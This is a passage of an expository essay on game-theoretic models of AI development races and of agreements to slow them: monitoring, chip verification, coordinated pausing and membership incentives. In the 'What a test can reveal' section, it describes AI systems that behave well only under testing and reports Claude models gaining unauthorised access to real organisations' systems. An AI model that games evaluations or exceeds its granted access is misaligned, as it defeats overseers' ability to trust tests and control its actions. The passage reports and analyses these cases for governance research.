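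Now consider one more month of delay. Let V be the amount by which it would reduce H if all N developers delayed together. Together they would lose only one month's discounting, r, since one of them still wins the prize. A developer that delays alone removes only V/N of the danger, and it also gives its rivals a better chance of the prize. If π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, the conditions for accepting another month are:

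- all developers choose one speed to maximise joint profit: V ≥ r
- each chooses its own speed, but speed does not affect the prize: V ≥ Nr
- each chooses its own speed and speed does affect the prize: V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. A month of delay must then reduce the accumulated danger by 0.25 percentage points under the joint rule, 0.75 without a contest for the prize, and about 8.3 in a race. In Gan's main scenario, V falls as research slows, so developers who accept a smaller reduction go slower. The resulting speeds are far apart:

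| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed for all, chosen for joint profit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One speed for all, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
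| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A share as small as 0.06% still gets there within six years because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

The first row is an input. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumes that half of all computing power goes to research and chooses κ so that racing developers settle on that share. The other rows follow from these choices. The model's contribution is to show that discounting and shared danger alone cannot explain so fast a race, and that competition for the prize has to explain the rest.

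Racing carries a higher probability of catastrophe than the joint rule, and how much of that gap the contest for the prize explains depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If each developer first counts the full danger its own research adds, removing the contest then closes only 39%. The average of the two orders is 65%. If racing at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the average drops to 44%, and the joint rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

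The figures for different numbers of developers are based on the assumption that adding a developer doesn't change the industry's total danger at any given speed. If each added developer brings its own danger, developers may choose to go slower as their number grows. In Gan's calculations, total risk still rises with each developer added, from one to five.

A voluntary pledge to keep to the joint speed would not last. Each developer would gain by speeding up, because at that speed another month of delay removes far less danger than a racing developer would need to justify waiting. The developers also fix their research shares at the start, so none can respond when another breaks the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hold back voluntarily because they see each other's progress and react to it.

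One developer's restraint reduces the risk only modestly. If one of the three drops to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit on all three would bring. But if the three are nearly tied and one slows slightly, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times a developer's ordinary business, and they speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the ratio at exactly three, so small acts of restraint near a tie produce no reaction.

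A safety regime that doesn't limit speed also has limited effect. If every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing developers put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave none for serving customers. The probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a joint rule on speed also applies. Gan places the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, in this category because it provides for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

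Publishing would work better in Gan's model. If every developer released its capability findings at once, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the joint speed. In practice, releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The model also leaves out what customers lose by waiting. The joint speed maximises the developers' combined profit, as a cartel would, so it is not necessarily the best speed for society.

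### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust?

Near the joint speed, Gan's race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gains by speeding up even if the others hold back. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to hold back if the other does and race only if the other races. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma because the winner would face the same extreme dangers as the loser.

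In a prisoner's dilemma, a pact must change the payoffs, for example with penalties, or members will leave, but in a trust dilemma it only has to convince each side that the other will hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face a trust dilemma when the hazard is 0.12 and each can see what the other is doing. If each learns this too late, both still prefer joint pacing, but each gains by racing in secret, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. At a hazard of 0.05 they face neither dilemma, because both would rather race.

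Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when states face each problem. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a pausing state that wins keeps control. Each state values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C, which may be larger than 1. The winner depends on the states' capabilities and on luck, and σ sets how much luck matters.

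Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, s the probability that a racing winner stays in control (0.85 here), and k = (1 − s)/σ, which measures the speed a state gains by racing. Then a state prefers to pause

- if its rival pauses, when C ≥ (Wq/(1 − s))(1 − exp(−k)) − 1
- if its rival races, when C ≥ (sWq/(1 − s))(exp(k) − 1) − 1

For two equally capable states, q is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

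| Winner's advantage W | Luck σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the world below the lower threshold Preemption, and racing is the only stable outcome there. In Safe Harmony, above the higher threshold, the only stable outcome is pausing. In Trust, between the two, both outcomes are stable, and each state pauses only if it expects the other to. Theory cannot settle which outcome people would reach in Trust, but laboratory races can offer some evidence. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or luck plays a larger role, because either change reduces what a state can gain by racing.

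The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1 and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.6 both pause, and below 1.4 both race. At C = 1, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races regardless, so the leader races too. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, and a pact there mainly has to persuade the laggard to pause.

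The word "pause" is somewhat misleading, because even if both states pause, one of them still wins and gets its superintelligence safely. The choice is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas somebody always builds it. The 15% sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If it falls to 5%, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equal states need a C of 2.9 instead of 1.6 before mutual pausing becomes stable. But the level of C above which they pause regardless drops from 8.9 to 5.2, because racing now gains them less.

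Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite polls showing public concern, a 2023 open letter in which over 30,000 people called for a six-month pause, and the safety institutes that several governments set up after the Bletchley Park summit that year. This evidence shows that more people take the danger seriously, but the thresholds depend on how a government weighs that danger against losing to a rival, which the evidence doesn't show. Roussel and colleagues themselves say that competition still dominates geopolitics.

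### A third developer outside the pact

Gan's model has several developers, but a common rule binds them all. The models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Roussel and colleagues have only two players. None of the three models shows what happens when two developers agree to hold back and a third stays out, which is the situation any partial safety coalition would face.

Suppose we extend Fudenberg and Koh's example by adding a third firm that always races and whose progress lowers each member's profit at the same rate β. The constant risk is 0.12, and the two members are level at the safety threshold. If the outsider is level with them, the members would do better to race, because the outsider sets the danger from the start and pacing gains them nothing.

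If the outsider is behind, the members can pace until it catches up. Suppose it is half a year behind at full speed. It closes the gap by half a unit a year, so it catches up after one year, and then all three race. Counting that year of safety, each member's payoff is 3.77, compared with 3.70 if the members had raced from the start, a gain of under 2%. With no outsider, pacing together was worth 6.67 and racing together 5.88, a gain of about 13%. Even if the outsider were too far behind to ever catch up, the members would gain only 8%, because its progress would keep reducing their profits.

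The outsider does better when the members pace than when they race, because it loses fewer customers to them and avoids a year of danger. It therefore has little reason to join unless it expects the pact to collapse without it. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more players would leave less room for a stable pause, although they did not model this. If the two leading developers form a pact, the size of their lead therefore determines how long they can hold back before an outsider sets the pace for everyone.

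## Can testing and monitoring stop members from breaking away?

A member will keep to an agreement on the pace of AI development if it expects to lose by breaking it. This requires that the other members can detect a breach early enough to make up the lost ground, and that they prefer responding to doing nothing. An inspector's report of a secret training run comes too late to act on if the new model has already overtaken everyone else's.

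### Two governments and a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts these conditions into one model. The players are two governments, not companies. One leads in AI, the other is six months behind, and they consider a 36-month pause in capability research during which safety research continues. Each government's payoff depends on what both do:

| What happens | Payoff to a government |
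|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

In a model with two governments, survival is worth 1 to each and control over AI is worth 4, which they split evenly unless one advances in secret without being caught. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2, so a joint pause is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each. Without monitoring, the governments face a prisoner's dilemma.

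Gan then adds monitoring. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings per month that would expose a secret advance. If the follower refuses, a race follows. If it accepts, each government pays 27 times m upfront and then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. If only one advances, the other may find out in time and can then restart its own programme or keep waiting.

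The threat to restart is credible here because racing late is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth only 0.6. A government that cared less about control, or thought a race between two sides was much more dangerous than one side racing alone, would prefer to wait. Its rival would know this, so no amount of inspection would deter a breach.

A cheat gets 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and 3.2 if not, so cheating stops paying once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. If the other side has w months to respond, that requires

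m ≥ 0.383/w

With 12 months to respond, 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average, are enough to deter a breach. Each government gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. The rate needed for deterrence reaches that maximum when the response time, w, falls to 6.9 months. With less time, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the pact is worth to its members.

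It takes less monitoring to deter a breach than to make it fail. With a 32% chance of discovery, a government that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to one half would take 0.058 findings a month at the very start of the pause, which is already slightly more than the two governments are willing to buy.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

When the leader stops, the follower can still learn from the leader's existing methods. In Gan's calibration, that learning supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first and less as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, which is how long the leader has to respond. During the pause, both countries keep adding chips at the same six-month doubling rate as in Gan's model of competing developers, so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power to close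 the same gap.

| Month of the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can hold until month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. From then on, both governments would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring to sustain cooperation.

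If monitoring costs half as much, the pact can hold through month 31.8. By then only about four months of the pause remain, the time the follower would need to catch up, so a later breach could not succeed before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pact can't start. Cooperation also ends sooner if governments can't restart their programmes immediately. It lasts until month 14.8 if a government needs one month to restart, and until month 10.9 if it needs two.

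The governments can also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and to verify it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, and the pact then holds through month 25.5. The follower could still catch up just as quickly, but each side has more to lose by cheating.

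These dates depend on assumptions. Gan says no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, and he assumes the follower always takes 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader. If that time also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4. The 10%, 20% and 40% risks are lower than those in his scenario of a race to advanced AI. With those higher risks, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond, and an agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

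What counts as a successful breach matters even more. Gan treats a breach as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In his calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the race first, in month 39.6. The time needed to overtake matters only if a government can do something decisive with a temporary lead. Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model when firms can hide their progress.

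Pacts between companies may not last as long. Rival developers in one country can buy the same chips and hire one another's staff, so they probably resemble Gan's near-equal countries more than his leader and follower. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. These two cannot start a pact at the basic cost of monitoring, but they can at half that cost. If the two are exactly equal, a secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead. No pact between equals holds at the basic cost if a six-month lead is decisive, but if a decisive lead is 12 months, a pact can hold for about a year.

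### Should chips report violations or prevent them?

Monitoring would be cheaper if AI chips could supply the evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers chips with a secure processor that can prove what the chip has computed or block certain computations. Governments could use these chips in two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only provide proof, and members respond to violations themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and members can change the rules only if all or most of them sign the change.

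Aarne and Petrie judge stability by what the first defector can expect to gain. Let W be the value of winning the AI race compared with keeping the present balance of power, which is worth 1. Let d be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p the chance that the first defector wins. Losing counts as zero, the same as a catastrophe. Defecting does not pay if

W(1 − d)p < 1

If d is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as p is below 74% when W is 1.5, or below 56% when W is 2. Aarne and Petrie also say that cooperation is stable at any p once d exceeds 1/W, but the limit that follows from their inequality is 1 − 1/W, which is one third when W is 1.5. They concede that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of zero, the 74% limit would drop to 61%.

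Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than the ruleset. Under the ruleset, no member can leave overnight, because its own chips enforce the rules. But if one state secretly finds a way around them, its rivals' chips remain restricted, and the state can refuse to sign any change that would release them. Under verification, the others can abandon the limits as soon as they detect a breach, which keeps p near one half. In Gan's model, the time that rivals need to unlock their chips is a delay in restarting, and each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months.

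Their conclusion would change if a few hours of forbidden computing could bring a decisive advantage, since no response would then be fast enough. They think this is implausible at present. Members also keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if verification failed and the regime collapsed, they could suddenly start racing with methods they had all avoided. Fear of such a race gives members a reason to stay, but the race itself would make a breakdown worse.

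A leading state may not want to join. With W at 1.5, a state that has an 80% chance of winning the race gains by joining only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to persuade the leader to join.

Both kinds of agreement also depend on the chips not being compromised. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart one in every thousand finished chips, chosen at random, which would give them a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. A government could still claim that some chips had gone missing and use them in secret.

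### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition in which checks on chips are central. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with current methods could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Other countries could join the agreement without a council seat, because the rules are easier to adjust when few members must consent.

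The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover new models trained with as much computation as some existing ones, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Members could keep using existing models.

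To enforce this, members would search for existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors physical access to them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Each leading power could also use its own intelligence services to check the other.

Counting chips is not enough, because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to less than one chip to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. The ban is harder to verify than the chip limits because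 people can develop ideas without a data centre.

The coalition would offer countries that join security and access to AI infrastructure. It would deny chips and chip-making equipment to those that do not, then impose sanctions, and finally disrupt projects that came close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that outsiders must also follow the coalition's limits, because a US pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without global enforcement, might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

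The proposal predicts that nearly every country would join once the two powers agree, but it offers no model of why they would agree and acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. It also leaves chips in place so that people can keep using AI, which means a government that openly quits could move quickly. If the chips were scrapped, rebuilding the industry might take a decade or more. Monitoring can expose a secret breach, but if a member quits openly, the coalition can rely only on its power to respond.

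### What a test can reveal

Testing a model doesn't show whether its developer has paused. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may be harmless or they may not have found the right method. Either way, they learn nothing about a second model that the developer did not submit, or about a training run still under way. To verify a pause, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Outside evaluators with the same access as an employee, which Anthropic has promised, could see more than those who receive only a finished model.

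A capable system may also behave well because it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that must pass 1,000 tests before being used 10,000 times, and that may prefer to misbehave only in real use. More tests of the same kind would help catch random faults, but not a system that can tell tests from real use.

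A developer may not know of a breach by its own models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations after OpenAI disclosed an incident in 2026. Anthropic found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A safety regime that relies on self-reporting would have missed these cases until a rival's disclosure prompted the search.

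Members also have to agree on what counts as failing a test. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to climate experiments in which players stopped contributing when they did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was, even though they preferred to cooperate. Developers who disagree about which capabilities are dangerous face a similar problem.

### When one failure stops everyone

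In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a testing arrangement called coordinated pausing. As the legal publication Lawfare describes it, testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer pauses work on it. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. Developers resume after the danger has been investigated and reduced and an agreed safety threshold has been met. Alaga and Schuett offered several versions, from voluntary to more binding, and the risk under competition law depends on which one developers choose.

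Companies have since adopted parts of the first half of this idea, but not the second. Mengesha found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had set capability levels at which they would tighten safeguards or hold back a model, but each company's levels applied only to itself. Mengesha describes the promises to stop as firm, but in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), none of 12 developers scored above 50% for its policy on halting development, and eight scored 25% or less.

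Under some developers' policies, a rival's dangerous model can give them more freedom to continue, whereas coordinated pausing would oblige them to stop. Meta's promise to stop applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release Meta from it. Anthropic has said that it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

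The two newest steps do not fill the gap. Signatories of the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), but the pause was its own decision and bound nobody else.

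Mengesha proposes a registry as a more modest alternative. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would tell a public authority what they would do in specified emergencies. They could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. Members would know before a crisis what to expect from one another, but the registry would not oblige anyone to pause when a rival's model fails.

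### Would a developer that expects to fail join?

Suppose there are two developers. A expects its model to fail in six rounds of testing out of ten, B expects to fail in one, and they never fail in the same round. Pausing alone costs a developer 10 and earns its rival 6, while a joint pause costs each of them 3. If a failed model goes ahead, the danger costs each developer 4. With these invented numbers, the average results per round are:

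| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No pact, and nobody pauses | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Only the developer whose model fails pauses | −5.4 | +2.6 |
| Both pause when either model fails | −2.1 | −2.1 |

A would refuse a pact that made it pause alone but would join one with a joint pause. It would accept pausing alone only if its loss from the danger of a failed model were at least 7.7 instead of 4. Joint pauses could therefore attract the developers whose models most need testing.

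B prefers the rule under which only the failing developer pauses, because it gains when A fails. If A has already promised to pause on its own, B has no reason to accept a joint rule, which would move it from +2.6 to −2.1. Unilateral promises can weaken the case for a shared one. A developer that wants others to pause with it might do better to promise to pause only if they do too.

The joint rule also gives developers whose models passed the test a reason to cheat. Once A's model has failed and A has paused, B can get 6 by secretly carrying on, compared with −3 if it pauses too. If A would resume work on discovering this, leaving each with −4, B gains from cheating unless it expects at least a 90% chance of discovery, compared with 32% in Gan's example. Monitoring under coordinated pausing therefore has to cover developers whose models passed as closely as those whose models failed.

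## Which rewards and penalties keep members in?

Monitoring exposes a member that cheats, but a member can also leave openly. In the earlier example of six identical developers, where each one's restraint benefits all six, a member of the full pact gets a payoff of 18 but could get 25.5 by leaving while the other five keep to it. Without added rewards or penalties, the pact shrinks to three members. Keeping all six requires a penalty that lowers the payoff from leaving by at least 7.5, or a reward that raises the payoff from staying by at least 7.5.

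### Pacts that need a minimum number of members

A minimum participation clause keeps a pact from taking effect until enough parties have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) observe in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* that these clauses are most common where the temptation to free-ride is strong.

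If the six developers' pact binds only as long as all six belong to it, a developer that leaves can't count on the others' restraint, and its payoff falls to 5.5 instead of rising to 25.5. A lower threshold holds fewer members:

| Members the pact needs | Members it keeps | Each member gets | A member who leaves gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
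| 6 | 6 | 18 | 5.5 | – |

The pact keeps exactly as many members as it needs to survive. If it needs four and has five, any one of the five can leave without ending it, and will get a payoff of 17.5 instead of 13.5.

If six identical developers didn't know which of them would end up outside, they would choose a threshold of six, since a threshold of five gives them only 15.5 on average. A developer that was sure it would be the outsider would prefer five. Countries seem to face a similar choice. Carraro and colleagues model a treaty in which countries choose the threshold, and find that a partial coalition forms with just enough members to meet it.

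Requiring all six developers to join also gives each of them a veto. If one refuses on any terms, no pact takes effect and all six are left at 5.5, when a pact of five could have given its members 13.5 each. The veto matters less if the most reckless developer sets the danger for everyone, because a pact of five would then achieve nothing, and the requirement keeps the five from slowing down in vain.

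As in the example of three developers, the remaining members may not carry out the threat, because five developers get 5.5 each if they let the pact lapse and 13.5 each if they waive the clause. Members could make the lapse automatic and a new pact slow to sign, but they can't promise never to negotiate again. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) notes that almost every international environmental treaty has such a clause, but that little is known about how well these clauses promote cooperation.

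A pact among AI companies would also need a threshold for taking effect. If the threshold were only a number of companies, five small ones could bring the pact into force while the leading companies stayed out and kept racing. A threshold based on shares of computing power would avoid this. The Montreal Protocol similarly counted consumption of ozone-depleting substances as well as the number of countries.

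### Paying a member to stay

Payments can help when developers value safety differently. In the earlier example of two developers with stakes of 1 and 0.5, any payment between 0.25 and 0.875 from the developer with the higher stake to the other leaves both better off than they were alone.

Identical developers are harder to keep in a pact this way. Three members could pay a fourth to join, since joining lowers its payoff by 1.5 and raises each of theirs by 2.5. If each of the three pays 0.5, each ends up with 9.5. But any of them could then leave the pact of four and get 11.5. Payments enlarge the pact only if the members that pay have already committed to staying.

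Payments can also fail because of their timing. A developer that receives one large payment can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments avoid this but last only while the payer has a reason to continue. Stafford and Trager (2022), in the preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution*, show how this can make a deal based on regular payments impossible. Each discovery widens the leader's advantage, and at some point the laggard is too far behind to race, so the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to start racing just before that point. The leader then has no reason to pay before then either, and the same reasoning works backwards until no deal is possible. This is most likely when discoveries come quickly and the final breakthrough is far away. In other cases payments do hold, sometimes where sharing technology does not.

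### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager's alternative is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. Their model has two states, one of which is ahead by some number of discoveries. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could turn out to be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and benefits its owner at the other's expense. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach that point.

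Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both race from then on. A laggard that breaks the deal gains a chance at the breakthrough, but it loses a free supply of discoveries and has to fund its own research and bear the harm from its own accidents.

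In one worked example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state if only that state has it, or 0.45 to each state if both do. Research costs 1 per period, and the accidents it causes reduce each state's payoff by 0.25 on average. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the other state loses 4. The deal to share discoveries holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one, the trailing state prefers to race because it may well overtake. If the lead is three or more, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

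The leader's refusal is easiest to understand when the gap is so large that the laggard has almost no chance of winning. If the leader keeps one discovery to itself, it permanently gains the 0.45 per period that the laggard would have taken. It loses 0.25 per period to accidents from the laggard's research, but only until the race ends. With the model's discounting, the gain is worth about 8.6 and the loss about 2.7. A distant laggard would gladly accept the deal, because its knowledge grows at the same average rate whether it receives discoveries or makes them, and the deal saves it 1.25 per period.

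Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. The laggard must be close enough to worry the leader but not so close that it thinks it has a good chance of winning. High stakes make a deal more likely. If the loser's penalty is 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has less to fear from a race and refuses to share, whatever the gap. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, though, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up by itself, so a large gap prevents the race without a deal.

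The deal can hold in two versions of the model that allow secrecy. In one, the laggard can research in secret, but this isn't worthwhile when, for example, the breakthrough is likely to take a long time or accidents do a lot of harm. In the other, the leader can hide its discoveries, so it hands them over one at a time on a fixed schedule.

The historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology, but countries without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between themselves and the countries that had them. The final text of 1968 added a right to share in peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. Stafford and Trager attribute this restraint partly to the bargain and partly to other causes, such as the protection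 that nuclear powers give their allies.

Stafford and Trager cite Swango, who denies that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help in return for signing, since the United States had not committed itself to help countries that signed and was willing to help some that didn't. They also cite studies in which countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

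For AI, the deal's largest limitation is that it doesn't slow the leader down. It removes one racer and that racer's accidents, but a safety coalition that wants a slower pace would need a further agreement to bind the leader. The states would also have to measure the gap, and Stafford and Trager leave open how to count discoveries in practice. They suggest that the leader could hand over everything it learned before a certain date.

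### Penalties on outsiders

A penalty reduces what a developer gets by staying outside. In the six-developer example, a fixed penalty of 1.5 is enough to hold a pact of four together, a penalty of 4 is enough for five, and 7.5 is enough for all six. If each member imposes its own penalty on every outsider, the total penalty rises with membership. At 1.5 per member, a lone outsider facing five members loses 7.5 and does equally well inside or out. At the same rate, an outsider facing a smaller pact gains by joining.

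In a 2015 article, the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. In his simulations, coalitions without penalties remained small and did little to cut emissions, while modest tariffs could attract many members. Tariffs worked less well when the club demanded a high carbon price, because joining then cost more.

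Nordhaus's evidence comes from a model, but the Montreal Protocol used trade penalties in practice. It barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and export markets. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The trade limits were not the only reason, since producers were also developing substitutes and richer members agreed in 1990 to fund poorer countries' costs.

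A threat to penalise outsiders works only if members are willing to carry it out. A modest tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, but a company that refuses to sell chips or cloud computing to an outsider loses the sale. Rival suppliers may also step in, which they could not do under the Montreal Protocol because its members made most of the restricted chemicals. An AI coalition can therefore penalise outsiders effectively only if its members control something that outsiders can't buy elsewhere. Advanced chips are the best candidate, and the proposal for a coalition led by the United States and China relies on them.

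### Compulsory and insured membership

Almost every US brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that can fine its members or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. A brokerage that left FINRA would have to give up its customers, so it could hardly free ride by leaving. The public benefit depends on how strict the rules are and how well FINRA enforces them.

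US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes INPO's founding chairman on why the operators needed one another: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. An operator that left would have to find other insurance and explain its departure to its regulator.

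The regulator seems to have mattered a great deal. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that INPO twice passed its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing accident risk. Rees also noted that INPO had few members, that regulation limited competition among them, and that the Commission stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's own effect is hard to judge because nearly every firm joined at once, which left no outsiders for comparison.

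### Responsible Care: members without much restraint

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself with little enforcement. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained over 100 management practices but no targets for pollution, and companies assessed their own progress. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

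Because this programme required so little of its members, a company that left would have saved little and lost a label that made it look like its more careful competitors. Members therefore had good reason to stay but only weak reasons to improve.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same part of the industry. The companies that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals. They also polluted more than others in their line of business and tended to be in dirtier lines of business. This pattern fits two motives for joining, since well-known companies lose the most when the industry's reputation suffers, and dirty ones gain the most from looking like everyone else.

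Membership didn't speed up improvement. In King and Lenox's simpler estimates, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies. Industry-wide emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members did not.

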